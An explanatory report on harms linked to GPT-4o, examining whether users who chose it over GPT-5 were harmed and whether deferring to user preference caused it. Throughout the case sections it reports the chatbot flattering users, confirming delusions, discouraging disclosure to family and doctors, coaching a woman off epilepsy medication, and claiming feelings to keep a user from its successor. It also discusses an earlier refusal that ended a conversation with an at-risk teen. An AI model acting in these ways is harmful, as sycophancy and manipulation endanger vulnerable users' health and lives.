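# Harm from older chatbots that users chose, and whether following user preferences causes it

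## What counts as harm from an older chatbot that a user chose?

GPT-4o is a large language model that OpenAI released in May 2024 to run its chatbot, ChatGPT. For over a year, users got it unless they selected another model. Some grew strongly attached to it, and when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, they protested until the company restored it for paying customers. That same month, families began suing OpenAI over the deaths of relatives. In several of the cases, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026), the person who died had talked with GPT-4o at length about suicide.

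Whether giving users the chatbot they prefer predictably harms some of them depends heavily on when they used it. Someone who used GPT-4o in early 2025 had usually opened ChatGPT without choosing a model. Someone who used it in ChatGPT that December had a paid account and could have picked the model's replacement from the same menu.

### From default model to menu item

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it made the model available to subscribers and, with a message cap, to free users (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users*). ChatGPT switched free users to the older GPT-3.5 when they reached the cap. GPT-4o soon became the default for hundreds of millions of people, according to VentureBeat (2025).

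The name GPT-4o covered a series of versions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in August, September and November 2024 and in January, March and April 2025. Some concerned file handling or technical subjects, while others changed the model's manner. The January version used more emoji, and early testers found the March version better at understanding what they implied. OpenAI withdrew the 25 April update after four days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with, flatter or validate users beyond what was accurate or warranted. The company went back to a March version that was still sycophantic, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, which carries a Wall Street Journal article. Two people who used GPT-4o a few months apart may therefore have talked to rather different chatbots, and a finding about the April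 version may not hold for the one that subscribers selected the following winter.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and at least seven other models from ChatGPT. There was no notice period, and old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent (Willison, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, 2025). The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit that the company would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and "watch usage to determine how long to support it". GPT-4o returned that weekend behind a setting for legacy models, and on 12 August it rejoined the main menu for all paid users (Thurrott, *ChatGPT's Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*). Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal. Free users got only GPT-5 (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts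 GPT-5 limits*, 2025).

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave users fifteen days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. According to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (OpenAI, 2026), Business, Enterprise and Edu customers kept the model until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task.

GPT-4o has remained available longer through the API, which other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 17 February 2026 as the end date for "chatgpt-4o-latest", which was updated to match the version in ChatGPT, and 23 October 2026 for the original May 2024 version. Two text versions, from August and November 2024, are scheduled to run until 14 January 2027. Both predate the 2025 updates, so a person who uses GPT-4o through another company's app in December 2026 will be talking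 to a slightly different model from the one OpenAI's subscribers lost.

### How many people still chose it

OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o partly on the grounds that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day in January 2026. The announcement didn't include the total number of users, so journalists assumed one. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, assumed 100 million daily users and estimated that about 100,000 people still used GPT-4o each day. Clubic assumed 800 million users and estimated 800,000. The 800 million figure counts weekly users, as Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT-4o on February 13* (2026) shows. A daily share fits a daily total better, which favours the lower estimate for any single day, though more people than that will have used the model over a week.

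Campaigners disputed the percentage. ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes a February 2026 petition in which they argued that ChatGPT had for months been moving people to GPT-5 automatically, so anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to switch back by hand, and that free users could not select it at all. The point about free users is fair. If OpenAI counted them in the total, 0.1% understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could choose it, and the announcement gave no separate share for subscribers. The number of GPT-4o users would still be 0.1% of the total, regardless of how many others could choose the model.

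### Three ways of deferring to users

User-preference deference means letting users' wishes determine which models stay available, how a company trains its models, or what a model says in a conversation. The history of GPT-4o includes a clear example of each.

Access deference is keeping a model available because users ask for it. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in August 2025. It later explained that some Plus and Pro subscribers had asked for more time to move their work over and had said they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

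Training deference means training or selecting models by signs of user approval, such as ratings and return visits. In August 2024 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that, based on experiments and comments, ChatGPT users "tend to prefer". The company said it would have liked to explain exactly how the replies differed but did not yet have good ways to measure that.

Conversational deference occurs when a model gives way to a user's wishes or beliefs within a single exchange. During the April 2025 episode, a user baiting ChatGPT asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. To Vima reproduces ChatGPT's reply, which said the user "might actually be closer to that" than they realized.

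A company can follow users' preferences about how a chatbot behaves while refusing to let them keep the model they chose. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it also said that requests from the model's users had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with controls for warmth and enthusiasm. While subscribers still had access to GPT-4o, OpenAI overrode their choice at the moments when it thought the choice of model mattered most. From October 2025, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT passed sensitive parts of a conversation, such as those with signs of acute distress, to GPT-5 Instant even when the user had selected a different non-reasoning model.

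The kinds can also reinforce one another. VentureBeat describes a loop in which training on human feedback made GPT-4o pleasing, people used it more because it pleased them, and heavy users then campaigned to keep it. The campaign doesn't by itself show that something was wrong with the model, because people petition in much the same way for products that serve them well. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon went further than VentureBeat and did treat the campaign as a sign of a problem.

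### Four things that get called a preference

Suppose a woman asks GPT-4o whether she should leave her boyfriend and gets a warm, confident yes. She gives the reply a thumbs-up and comes back the next evening to talk more. When GPT-5 is released and answers the same sort of question with questions of its own, she switches back to GPT-4o. A year later she learns how readily GPT-4o would have backed the opposite decision, and she wishes she had never asked. Her thumbs-up, her return, her switch back and her regret could each be taken as her preference, but the regret contradicts the other three.

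Approving a reply is the easiest of these choices to record, but it covers the shortest time, because a thumbs-up shows only how the user felt within seconds of reading the answer. Coming back covers days or weeks, but people return to a chatbot out of habit, for work, or because they have nobody else to talk to, and a count of visits can't distinguish between these reasons.

Choosing a model from a menu is better evidence of a preference between models, because it takes some effort. Figures that Altman released after the GPT-5 launch, quoted by Willison (2025), show that most people had been using whatever model ChatGPT gave them. Before GPT-5, fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of Plus subscribers used a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers) on a given day. Once GPT-5 began to select the model for them, the shares rose to 7% and 24%. The hundreds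 of millions of people who used GPT-4o while it was the default are therefore much weaker evidence of who wanted it than the far fewer people who sought it out after August 2025.

The preference that matters most for judging whether a company did right by its users is the one they would endorse on reflection and with full information, and no company logs that. A user can choose a model from a menu deliberately and still be badly informed. Just before the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI published a statement, quoted by Willison, that GPT-4o had in some instances fallen short "in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". Anyone who asked for the model back could in principle have read that, but a person whose delusion the chatbot has been reinforcing is poorly placed to apply the warning to themselves.

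### The test for a chosen older model

An older model is one that stays available after its maker has released a newer one meant to replace it. A case counts here only if a newer model was available, the user stayed with or returned to the older one, and harm followed. Harm covers death, psychiatric crisis (including delusions), and serious damage to someone's relationships, work or finances. Distress at losing GPT-4o is real, but it comes from withdrawing the model, so it has to be weighed separately.

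For GPT-4o the dates do much of the sorting.

| Period | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Can a harm count? |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to 6 August 2025 | Default model for most users | No, since its replacement was not yet out |
| 7 August 2025 until its return that weekend | Unavailable to most users | No |
| The August 2025 return to 13 February 2026 | On the menu for paying users only | Yes, if the user selected it |
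| After 13 February 2026 | Gone, except in some organisations' Custom GPTs until 3 April | Only if the user knowingly went back to it, for instance through the API |

Some cases are hard to classify. Before August 2025, subscribers could already select other models released after GPT-4o, but OpenAI presented these as specialised tools or research previews, so subscribers who stayed with GPT-4o were hardly rejecting its successor. A harder case is the person who came to depend on GPT-4o while it was the default and then asked for it back. Their later use passes the test, but their attachment formed when there was no replacement to turn down, which weakens any claim that they weighed two models and took the riskier one. Someone who used GPT-4o through another company's app in 2026 may not have known which model it was, in which case they chose only the app.

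The test establishes the order of events, but not whether the model caused the harm. The order would look the same if people who were already in trouble were the most drawn to a warm and agreeable chatbot.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The evidence on causation runs from weak to strong, roughly in this order: allegation, transcript, population count, model comparison, randomised experiment.

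Most of the individual cases are known through complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. A complaint can include dates, subscription details and the name of the model, but its claims are allegations until proven, and lawyers select what goes into it. A transcript is stronger evidence because it records what the user wrote and what the chatbot answered, and it can establish conversational deference with little doubt. But it doesn't show what the same person would have done after talking to GPT-5, or to nobody. Transcripts from late 2025 are harder to interpret because OpenAI was by then redirecting some sensitive exchanges, so a conversation begun in GPT-4o may contain replies from another model.

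A population count measures how often something happens across a large number of users or conversations. It needs a denominator, which collections of cases usually lack. The Human Line Project, a victim-support group, has compiled roughly 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. GPT-4o was the default in the most widely used chatbot for over a year, so it would likely dominate such a list even if it were no more dangerous than its rivals. The 300 cases are good evidence that the problem exists, but very weak evidence of how common it is. A population count does give a rate, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot caused the trouble or attracted people who already had it.

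In a model comparison, researchers send the same messages to an older and a newer model and score the replies. This isolates the difference between the models, which no number of case histories can do, but it measures only the replies. Researchers need other evidence to determine how far a worse reply leads to a worse outcome for the reader.

Only a randomised experiment on people solves the problem of who picks which model, because it assigns the models by chance. The A/B tests that companies run, in which different users get different versions of a product, have this design, but a company may well use them to find out what people like without ever checking what happens to them. No ethics board would let researchers assign suicidal people to a sycophantic chatbot, so experiments that look for harm tend to measure mild, short-term outcomes, such as a shift in confidence or in willingness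 to apologise. Any conclusion about psychiatric crises has to be inferred from these milder effects.

The ranking of evidence nearly reverses when the question is whether the user chose the model. An experiment that assigns people to a chatbot can't show this, because it removes their choice. The best evidence is a dated transcript or an account record, but often there is only a complaint.

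## Who was harmed after choosing GPT-4o over a newer model?

Lawsuits against OpenAI name two people who died after using GPT-4o when its replacement, GPT-5, was available. Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado, died in the autumn of 2025. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, died in February 2026. Gordon welcomed GPT-4o back in writing, so he almost certainly preferred it to GPT-5. The evidence that Wan chose it is less direct and depends on how ChatGPT's menu worked.

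### Austin Gordon

Gordon started using ChatGPT in early 2023, mainly to write silly stories and jokes to share with his partner, Megan Jones. On Valentine's Day 2024 he told the chatbot he loved it, to see how it would answer, and it replied that it appreciated him too. OpenAI released GPT-4o later that year, and by 2025 the chatbot was answering the same words with "I love you too", according to *Tell Everyone*, a 404 Media article about Jones and her loss.

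His mother, Stephanie Gray, describes a similar change in her 2026 complaint against OpenAI and Sam Altman, which Futurism's *ChatGPT Killed a Man After OpenAI Brought Back “Inherently Dangerous” GPT-4o* (2026) covers in detail. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, Gray alleges, her son began to treat ChatGPT as something between a therapist and a close friend, although he was also seeing a human therapist and a psychiatrist. By the end of 2024 he was calling the chatbot Juniper, and it was calling him Seeker. In April 2025 he asked whether it now knew him better than anyone else on the planet, and it answered that it did and that it wasn't leaving.

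Around then, Gordon broke up with Jones for the last time. Soon afterwards he told ChatGPT that he still loved her and wanted her back. According to 404 Media, ChatGPT agreed with him that getting back together was a bad idea for now, and promised that he could keep talking to it no matter what he did.

On 7 August, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o. The transcripts in the complaint show that Gordon found GPT-5 frustrating and was relieved to get the earlier model back. "Hey, it's the old model Juniper!" he wrote on 12 August, the day GPT-4o returned to the main menu for paying users. The chatbot replied that he had no idea how good it was to hear his voice again. When he said he felt he had lost something, it claimed to have felt the break too. It said GPT-5 had tried to wear its robe and speak its lines, but "it didn't love you the way I do".

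Gordon meets every condition for having chosen an older model. GPT-5 was available to him, he had tried it, he knew that GPT-4o was older, and he went on using GPT-4o for eleven weeks. Futurism doesn't mention a subscription, but he must have had one to select GPT-4o. However, his attachment began before he made that choice. He had been talking to Juniper since 2024, and his experience with GPT-5, at most five days, gave him little to compare with that.

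GPT-4o's reply that day also makes it harder to infer his preference from his later behaviour. The model had no experience of the days when it was offline and did not know what GPT-5 felt for anyone, so it made up a reply that suited a man who had missed it. The reply also gave him a reason to stay away from GPT-5. If OpenAI counted his visits over the following weeks as a sign that GPT-4o served him well, some of those visits may have resulted from replies like this one.

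On 28 August Gordon asked about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents had just sued OpenAI over his suicide. ChatGPT first dismissed the story as a rumour. When Gordon produced evidence, it called the case a "collapse of every safeguard". Gordon then wrote that Raine's chats echoed the way ChatGPT talked to him. ChatGPT answered that the intimacy they had built was "exactly what can go wrong" but could be healing when done well, and said it was aware of the danger.

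Of the two cases, this exchange comes closest to an informed choice. Six weeks before the conversation that preceded his death, Gordon knew that another user had died, saw the resemblance to his own chats and asked about it. Many people who choose a product think less about its risks. But he asked the chatbot whose safety was in doubt, and it replied that his situation was different. Futurism doesn't report whether he also raised it with his therapist or psychiatrist.

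He opened a new chat on 8 October, which eventually ran to 289 pages. It began, in his words, as a joke about the state of the world. He asked for help understanding what the end of consciousness might be like, and ChatGPT responded with long passages presenting death as neutral and painless. The next day it helped him rewrite *Goodnight Moon*, a picture book he had loved as a child, as a farewell. He returned to the subject of death over the following weeks, and in one reply ChatGPT called his preference for a quiet ending "deeply sane". Futurism, which read the whole conversation, found that ChatGPT mentioned the suicide hotline once.

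Gordon sent his last message on 28 October. His death was discovered on 2 November, and investigators concluded it was suicide. He had left notes asking his friends and family to look through his ChatGPT history and read that conversation in particular.

Gray's complaint attributes the October replies to GPT-4o. This is probably right for most of them, but by then OpenAI was redirecting some sensitive exchanges to GPT-5 Instant, and a long discussion of death is the kind of conversation it meant to redirect. Either OpenAI rarely redirected this conversation, or GPT-5 Instant wrote some of the 289 pages. Futurism's account doesn't separate the replies by model, so only OpenAI's records could show which model wrote each one. If the newer model wrote some of them, Gordon's choice of GPT-4o explains less of what happened to him.

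OpenAI did not immediately respond when Futurism asked for comment. Gray accuses the company of releasing an "inherently dangerous" product without warning users about the risks to their mental health. She also alleges that users like her son never learned what OpenAI had changed in GPT-4o, when, or how the changes might affect the replies. That allegation gives some reason to doubt that his choice was informed. OpenAI did publish notes on its updates, but they were brief, and the model's name in the menu stayed the same throughout.

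### Bowen Wan

Wan's parents, Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu, sued OpenAI and Altman on 27 October 2026. The New York Times published an investigation the same day, after reviewing all of Wan's ChatGPT transcripts. The transcripts contain more than 270,000 messages in English and Chinese, according to *Seattle Woman Died After Following ChatGPT's Medical Advice* (Cara, 2026). The Times discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its account and the complaint agree on the main events.

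Rosenbluth's *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything*, in the Times, describes how Wan relied on the chatbot through illness, loneliness and the loss of her job. Wan had lived with epilepsy since she was 14. Around 2021 her medication stopped working, her seizures returned, sometimes more than once a day, and she went on disability leave from Amazon. She rarely left her apartment except to buy groceries. She started using ChatGPT in 2023 for advice on relationships, health insurance and disability benefits, and in March 2025 she told it she had begun to see it as a friend. That year she averaged more than 1,500 messages a week and called her parents less often. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*, citing the complaint, reports 10,761 messages in September 2025 alone.

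ChatGPT was helping Wan work around her doctors in May 2025, three months before GPT-5 came out. The Indian Express' *When ChatGPT's medical advice led to tragedy*, which carries the Times investigation, reports that she asked about an antidepressant she feared would dull her thinking. The chatbot drafted messages to her neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, requesting a different drug at a very low dose. Poolos, who didn't know that ChatGPT was involved, replied that such a low dose was unlikely to help. When Wan then asked whether she could accept his prescription and take less of it without telling him, ChatGPT answered, "Yes, you can absolutely do that."

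By then a newer epilepsy drug, lamotrigine, had cut her seizures to a few a month, though it sometimes made it harder for her to find words. In November 2025 Amazon told her that her job would end the following February. She was applying for permanent residency in the United States and needed a new job by mid-February to stay in the country. She would have to go through long technical interviews in English, and she was afraid the drug would make her fail them.

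In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about taking less lamotrigine. It called the idea reasonable and, as she pressed further, drew up a plan for her to stop taking the drug within weeks. At first it also suggested that she consult a physician, but within hours it was praising her for no longer "relying on a doctor's prescription". Poolos told the Times that he would not have considered taking her off a drug that was clearly working, and that advising it would have been malpractice.

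On 29 January she had an appointment with her primary care doctor. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT told her beforehand not to mention the plan. She declined a blood test that would have revealed how little of the drug was left in her system, and the chatbot praised her "very robust avoidance strategy". (The conversation was partly in Chinese, and the Times gives what may be the same phrase as a "solid avoidance strategy".) By coincidence, OpenAI announced the same day that it would withdraw GPT-4o.

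She soon had symptoms that resembled her earlier seizures. She lost stretches of time, and at one point could not understand what she was reading. In early February she fell silent for minutes during a phone call with her father, who had just pleaded with her to listen to her doctors. The next day she described the episode to ChatGPT and asked whether it might not be a major issue, and the chatbot told her not to worry too much about her health.

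Wan expressed worry about coming off the drug at least 158 times, by the New York Times's count. Cox Media Group's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) reports, from the same logs, that ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but mostly did not. On 9 February she reported a seizure and trouble speaking, and the complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her to carry on. In one of her last messages she wrote that her brain felt exhausted and asked whether she should take some of her medication. ChatGPT told her to take none the next day, according to 24 Chasa's *Жена почина след съвет от ChatGPT да намали лекарствата си*, which repeats the Times's reporting.

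Her final message, on the evening of 11 February, was about pain in her head. The reply called the pain "not dangerous" and said her brain was working to rebuild itself, according to IBTimes UK's *Don't Tell Your Doctor*. Her job at Amazon ended the same day. She died on or about 12 February, and a family friend found her two days later. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, a diagnosis used when a person with epilepsy dies with no other evident cause. Her lamotrigine level was about a fifth of the therapeutic minimum.

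The woman's mother said of the messages, "It's like she was under a spell," according to the Times, as quoted in Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026).

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the case an "incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. The company said that newer models are better at recognising when someone may need urgent attention, and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. OpenAI had not answered in court when IBTimes UK published *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, shortly after the family filed suit.

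The response is accurate about the present, but OpenAI still offered GPT-4o on the day Wan died and removed it the day after. EURweb's *OpenAI Sued After Seattle Woman With Epilepsy Dies Following ChatGPT Medication Advice* summarises her family's argument that OpenAI kept the older model available for months after publishing a report in October 2025 that found GPT-5 safer in conversations about self-harm and emotional reliance. The report is more relevant to Gordon's case than to Wan's, because it appeared in the month of his last conversation and covered what he was talking about, whereas Wan was asking for medical advice. Wan's family also argues that OpenAI should have made advice on prescription drugs strictly off-limits, which would have applied to every model.

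### Did Wan choose GPT-4o?

The complaint attributes the medication plan to GPT-4o, but Cara describes it as the model that Wan "largely used", so Wan may also have used others. OpenAI's statement about an older version doesn't establish which model it was, because it could also describe the original GPT-5. Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI αποσύρει το GPT-4o εν μέσω νομικών και κοινωνικών πιέσεων* reports that the company withdrew five models from ChatGPT that Friday, including the original GPT-5.

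If the complaint is right about the model, she must have selected GPT-4o at some point, because by January 2026 it had not been the default for months. If the campaigners are also right about automatic switching to GPT-5, she would have had to switch back to GPT-4o more than once.

Her subscription is weaker evidence that she preferred GPT-4o than it might seem. The tabloid RadarOnline, in *Full Story of How ChatGPT Is Facing Lawsuits Over Its Alleged Role* (2026), reports that she paid $200 a month for a plan that included GPT-4o. The much cheaper Plus plan also included it, so she didn't need to spend that much to keep the model. Somebody who sends over 10,000 messages in a month has an obvious reason to buy the biggest plan, whatever model she prefers. But because she paid for that plan, it's very unlikely that she lacked a newer alternative.

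Cara, Mint and IBTimes UK don't quote Wan on GPT-5 or its successors, or explain why she was using GPT-4o. She may have compared the models and preferred GPT-4o's manner or its Chinese. She may equally have gone back to it in August, as many subscribers did, and never opened the model menu again. The order of events is consistent with her choosing GPT-4o over a newer model, but nothing in these accounts shows her comparing the two, as Gordon did when he complained about GPT-5 and welcomed GPT-4o's return.

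Her messages also don't fit well with the idea that the chatbot simply did what she wanted. She wanted to speak fluently in her interviews, but she was also frightened of what was happening to her, and the chatbot consistently supported the plan despite her fear. Some of her questions invited reassurance, such as whether the episode on the phone was a major issue. But when she asked near the end whether to take some of her medication, she was offering to back out of the plan. A chatbot that deferred to the user's latest suggestion would have agreed, but this one held her to the plan they had made together. Conversational deference fits the January exchanges, when she kept pushing for more and got it, better than the February ones.

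### Other users who stayed with GPT-4o

Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian, paid for GPT-4o but is not a third case, because he was harmed more than four months before GPT-5 was released. According to Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, the complaint filed on his behalf, GPT-4o became his default in May 2024 and he subscribed that year, when OpenAI was promoting the model to everyone. In March 2025, during a manic episode, he came to believe that he was Jesus Christ. The complaint quotes replies in which GPT-4o confirmed this and later spoke to him as God. Lines attempted suicide on 28 March.

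His case still helps in judging how well return visits indicate preference. Lines was writing to GPT-4o again by 3 April, while still in hospital, and used it almost daily through April and May, until he came out of the episode with the help of medical professionals. A company that measured satisfaction by how often users return would have counted him as very satisfied.

The better-known deaths also happened too early to count. Besides Wan's, RadarOnline lists three, including Adam Raine's, from February, April and July 2025. Cara refers to dozens of lawsuits over suicides, murders and other dangerous situations linked to chatbots, but that total includes companies other than OpenAI and doesn't separate people who chose an older model from people who used whatever model they were given. That leaves two identified cases in which someone used GPT-4o after 12 August 2025 and came to serious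 harm, and only Gordon's includes direct evidence that the user preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5.

A small number is partly to be expected, because far more people used GPT-4o while it was the default than selected it afterwards. Even if it was just as dangerous in both periods, nearly all the harm would fall in the first. Other cases from that winter may also not have reached a court yet, since Wan's parents filed their lawsuit more than eight months after she died.

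Lawyers who find such cases have little reason to hide them, because a company that withdrew a model and then brought it back had a second chance to consider whether it was safe. Wan's family already uses the model's continued availability against OpenAI. The existing complaints are therefore less likely to contain many more unnoticed examples. This reasoning doesn't apply to harms that rarely lead to a lawsuit. Someone who went back to GPT-4o in September 2025 and lost a marriage or a job over the following months would probably not appear in any court record.

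## Which other cases are cited, and how far had the user chosen the chatbot?

The best-known deaths linked to GPT-4o happened before GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025. Adam Raine died in April 2025, Sam Nelson in May and Alice Carrier in July. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in early August, and police found their bodies two days before the launch. These cases may show what a sycophantic chatbot can do to people who use whatever model they are given, but they don't show what happens to people who turn down a newer one.

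In other cases, users chose the chatbot more deliberately. Some people downloaded a companion app because they wanted a chatbot to be close to, and a person can also seek out a model with looser rules. Neither choice is the same as preferring an older model to its replacement, but both help show whether people come to harm from chatbots they deliberately picked.

### Crises while GPT-4o was the default

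*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The reporters date the crises mainly to the spring and summer of 2025, when GPT-4o was the default, but they don't sort the cases by model. Like the Human Line Project's list, their count gives no rate. It is probably also well below the true number, because reporters can only count cases they hear about.

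Raine, a 16-year-old in California, signed up in 2024 for help with schoolwork and began confiding in ChatGPT about suicide. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended, and in its final messages it helped him with his plan. OpenAI has responded that ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that he had also looked for information elsewhere, including on another AI platform. If he did use another platform, the fact that he kept talking to ChatGPT is some evidence that he preferred it, though he had no newer version of it to reject.

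Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, started using ChatGPT in 2023 to fix problems with computers and game consoles. She had a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reports her mother's allegation that Carrier told ChatGPT of suicidal thoughts about 41 times between January 2024 and her death on 2 July 2025. The first of these alleged messages came months before GPT-4o existed, so that model can't have started the thoughts.

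According to the complaint, as summarised by Hamit (2026) in *OpenAI sued by Canadian mother alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter’s suicide*, ChatGPT at first directed Carrier to emergency services, but took on the role of "a confidant, a best friend, and a therapist" after updates meant to make it sound more human. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports one referral to a crisis line in March 2024, two months before OpenAI released GPT-4o. The night before Carrier died, the chatbot told her, "I'm not going to push that."

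Soelberg was a 56-year-old former tech worker who lived with his 83-year-old mother in Greenwich, Connecticut. He posted hours of videos in which he scrolled through chats where ChatGPT told him that he wasn't mentally ill, that people were conspiring against him and that he had a divine purpose. Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT also told him his mother was watching him and agreed that she had tried to poison him. According to *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025), the published chats contain no specific conversation about killing her or himself. The estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the rest.

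Soelberg had made a more informed choice than Raine or Carrier. In October 2024 he began posting videos that compared AI chatbots, so he knew something of ChatGPT's rivals when he settled on it as his closest friend. But his mother, Adams, was also harmed, and the complaint describes her as "an innocent third party who never used ChatGPT". Even if he would have defended his choice of chatbot on reflection and with full information, his preference couldn't justify a risk to her.

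All of these people were using versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI was willing to keep in service. The April 2025 update, which OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy, came out two weeks after Raine's death, and Nelson, Carrier and Soelberg could have used it for only four days out of many months of conversation. If the model contributed to these deaths, it was mostly through the versions that hundreds of millions of people used every day, and OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the April update would have done little to prevent the deaths.

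### Allan Brooks

Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario whose first name some reports spell Alan, survived. According to his complaint, he used ChatGPT as a "resource tool" for more than two years before it changed without warning (Ortutay, 2025, *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help*). The trouble began on 6 May 2025, according to Milton (2026) in *Man vs. Machine*. Over the next three weeks, the chatbot persuaded him that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory. It told him that his formula would break the internet and that he should warn national security agencies. He had no history of mental illness. He now claims severe financial and emotional harm and the loss of his reputation.

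Brooks talked with ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days and asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, according to a New York Times account carried by DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Each time, the chatbot assured him that the discovery was real. Brooks reached the free version's limit in the first week and took out a $20-a-month subscription, according to the blogger jaetakeuchi's *The AI Spiral*, which draws on the same account.

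Like Michael Lines, Brooks would have looked satisfied to a company that counted his visits, and he had also started paying. But he kept explicitly asking for the truth, so his case is a poor example of a chatbot harming someone by doing what he wanted. The evidence is firmer than in most of these cases because Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, has studied the full chats (Fortune, 2025).

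Brooks escaped with the help of Google's chatbot, Gemini, which told him that the scenario wasn't real. Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here’s How It Happens* (2025) explains that Gemini got the whole story in a single first message, while ChatGPT had built it up with him over many exchanges. GPT-4o might have done as well in a fresh conversation, and Gemini as badly after 300 hours, so the episode is weak evidence that one model is better than the other. In October 2025 Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old American, died by suicide. His father's lawsuit alleges that Gemini had convinced Gavalas he was on a covert mission to free a sentient AI wife.

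OpenAI has also faced a lawsuit over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, whose parents allege that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. He died on 22 April 2026, more than two months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. He may have begun his conversations earlier, but any he had in the app that spring were with a newer model. The allegation counts against treating this kind of harm as a fault of one old model, though a single allegation can't show that the newer models are as dangerous as GPT-4o.

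### Sam Nelson, before and after GPT-4o

Nelson, a student at the University of California, Merced, asked ChatGPT similar questions before and after GPT-4o came out. SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) describes 18 months of his logs, which his mother gave to reporters. On 19 November 2023, when he was 18, he asked about a drug he planned to take and said he wanted to avoid an overdose. ChatGPT refused to answer and told him to see a health professional. He replied that he hoped he wouldn't overdose and closed the tab.

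His parents' complaint includes another refusal, from 9 April 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May. By December, according to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026), ChatGPT was giving him the pros and cons of using one drug to come down from another. It later helped him plan his drug use and praised his judgement. He died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025, at 19. In the complaint, his parents attribute the change in ChatGPT's answers to the release of GPT-4o, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*.

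If that is right, the older model was safer for Nelson. Moving everyone to the newest model would have taken him from a chatbot that refused his questions to one that answered them. He would presumably have welcomed the move, since he kept asking. A model's age is only a rough guide to its safety. The argument against keeping GPT-4o available depends on GPT-5 having been better in the ways that mattered, and its later release can't establish that.

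The comparison is still weaker than an experiment, because several things changed at once. OpenAI changed the model and also rewrote its Model Spec, the written guide to how its models should behave. The complaint cites the guide's instruction to "inform - not influence" on subjects including drugs, which OpenAI could have applied to an older model too. ChatGPT had also begun to tailor its replies to what it had stored about him. That storage was full by the time he died, and SFGATE says his earlier conversations heavily shaped the answers he got.

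Nelson's use of ChatGPT also changed, from a few dozen messages a month in early 2023 to about 1,400 shortly before he died, and he got better at wording his questions to get answers. On 3 February 2025 ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, still warned him firmly at first that it was not safe to combine two drugs at a high dose. He changed "high dose" to "moderate amount" and got specific advice. To isolate the effect of the model, somebody would have to send his 2025 messages to the 2023 version of ChatGPT and see whether it also gave specific advice.

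A refusal isn't necessarily safe, either. The 2023 reply withheld a dangerous answer, but it also ended the conversation with an 18-year-old who had just said he was going to take something and was afraid of taking too much. He might have done better with a chatbot that kept talking and was frank about the danger.

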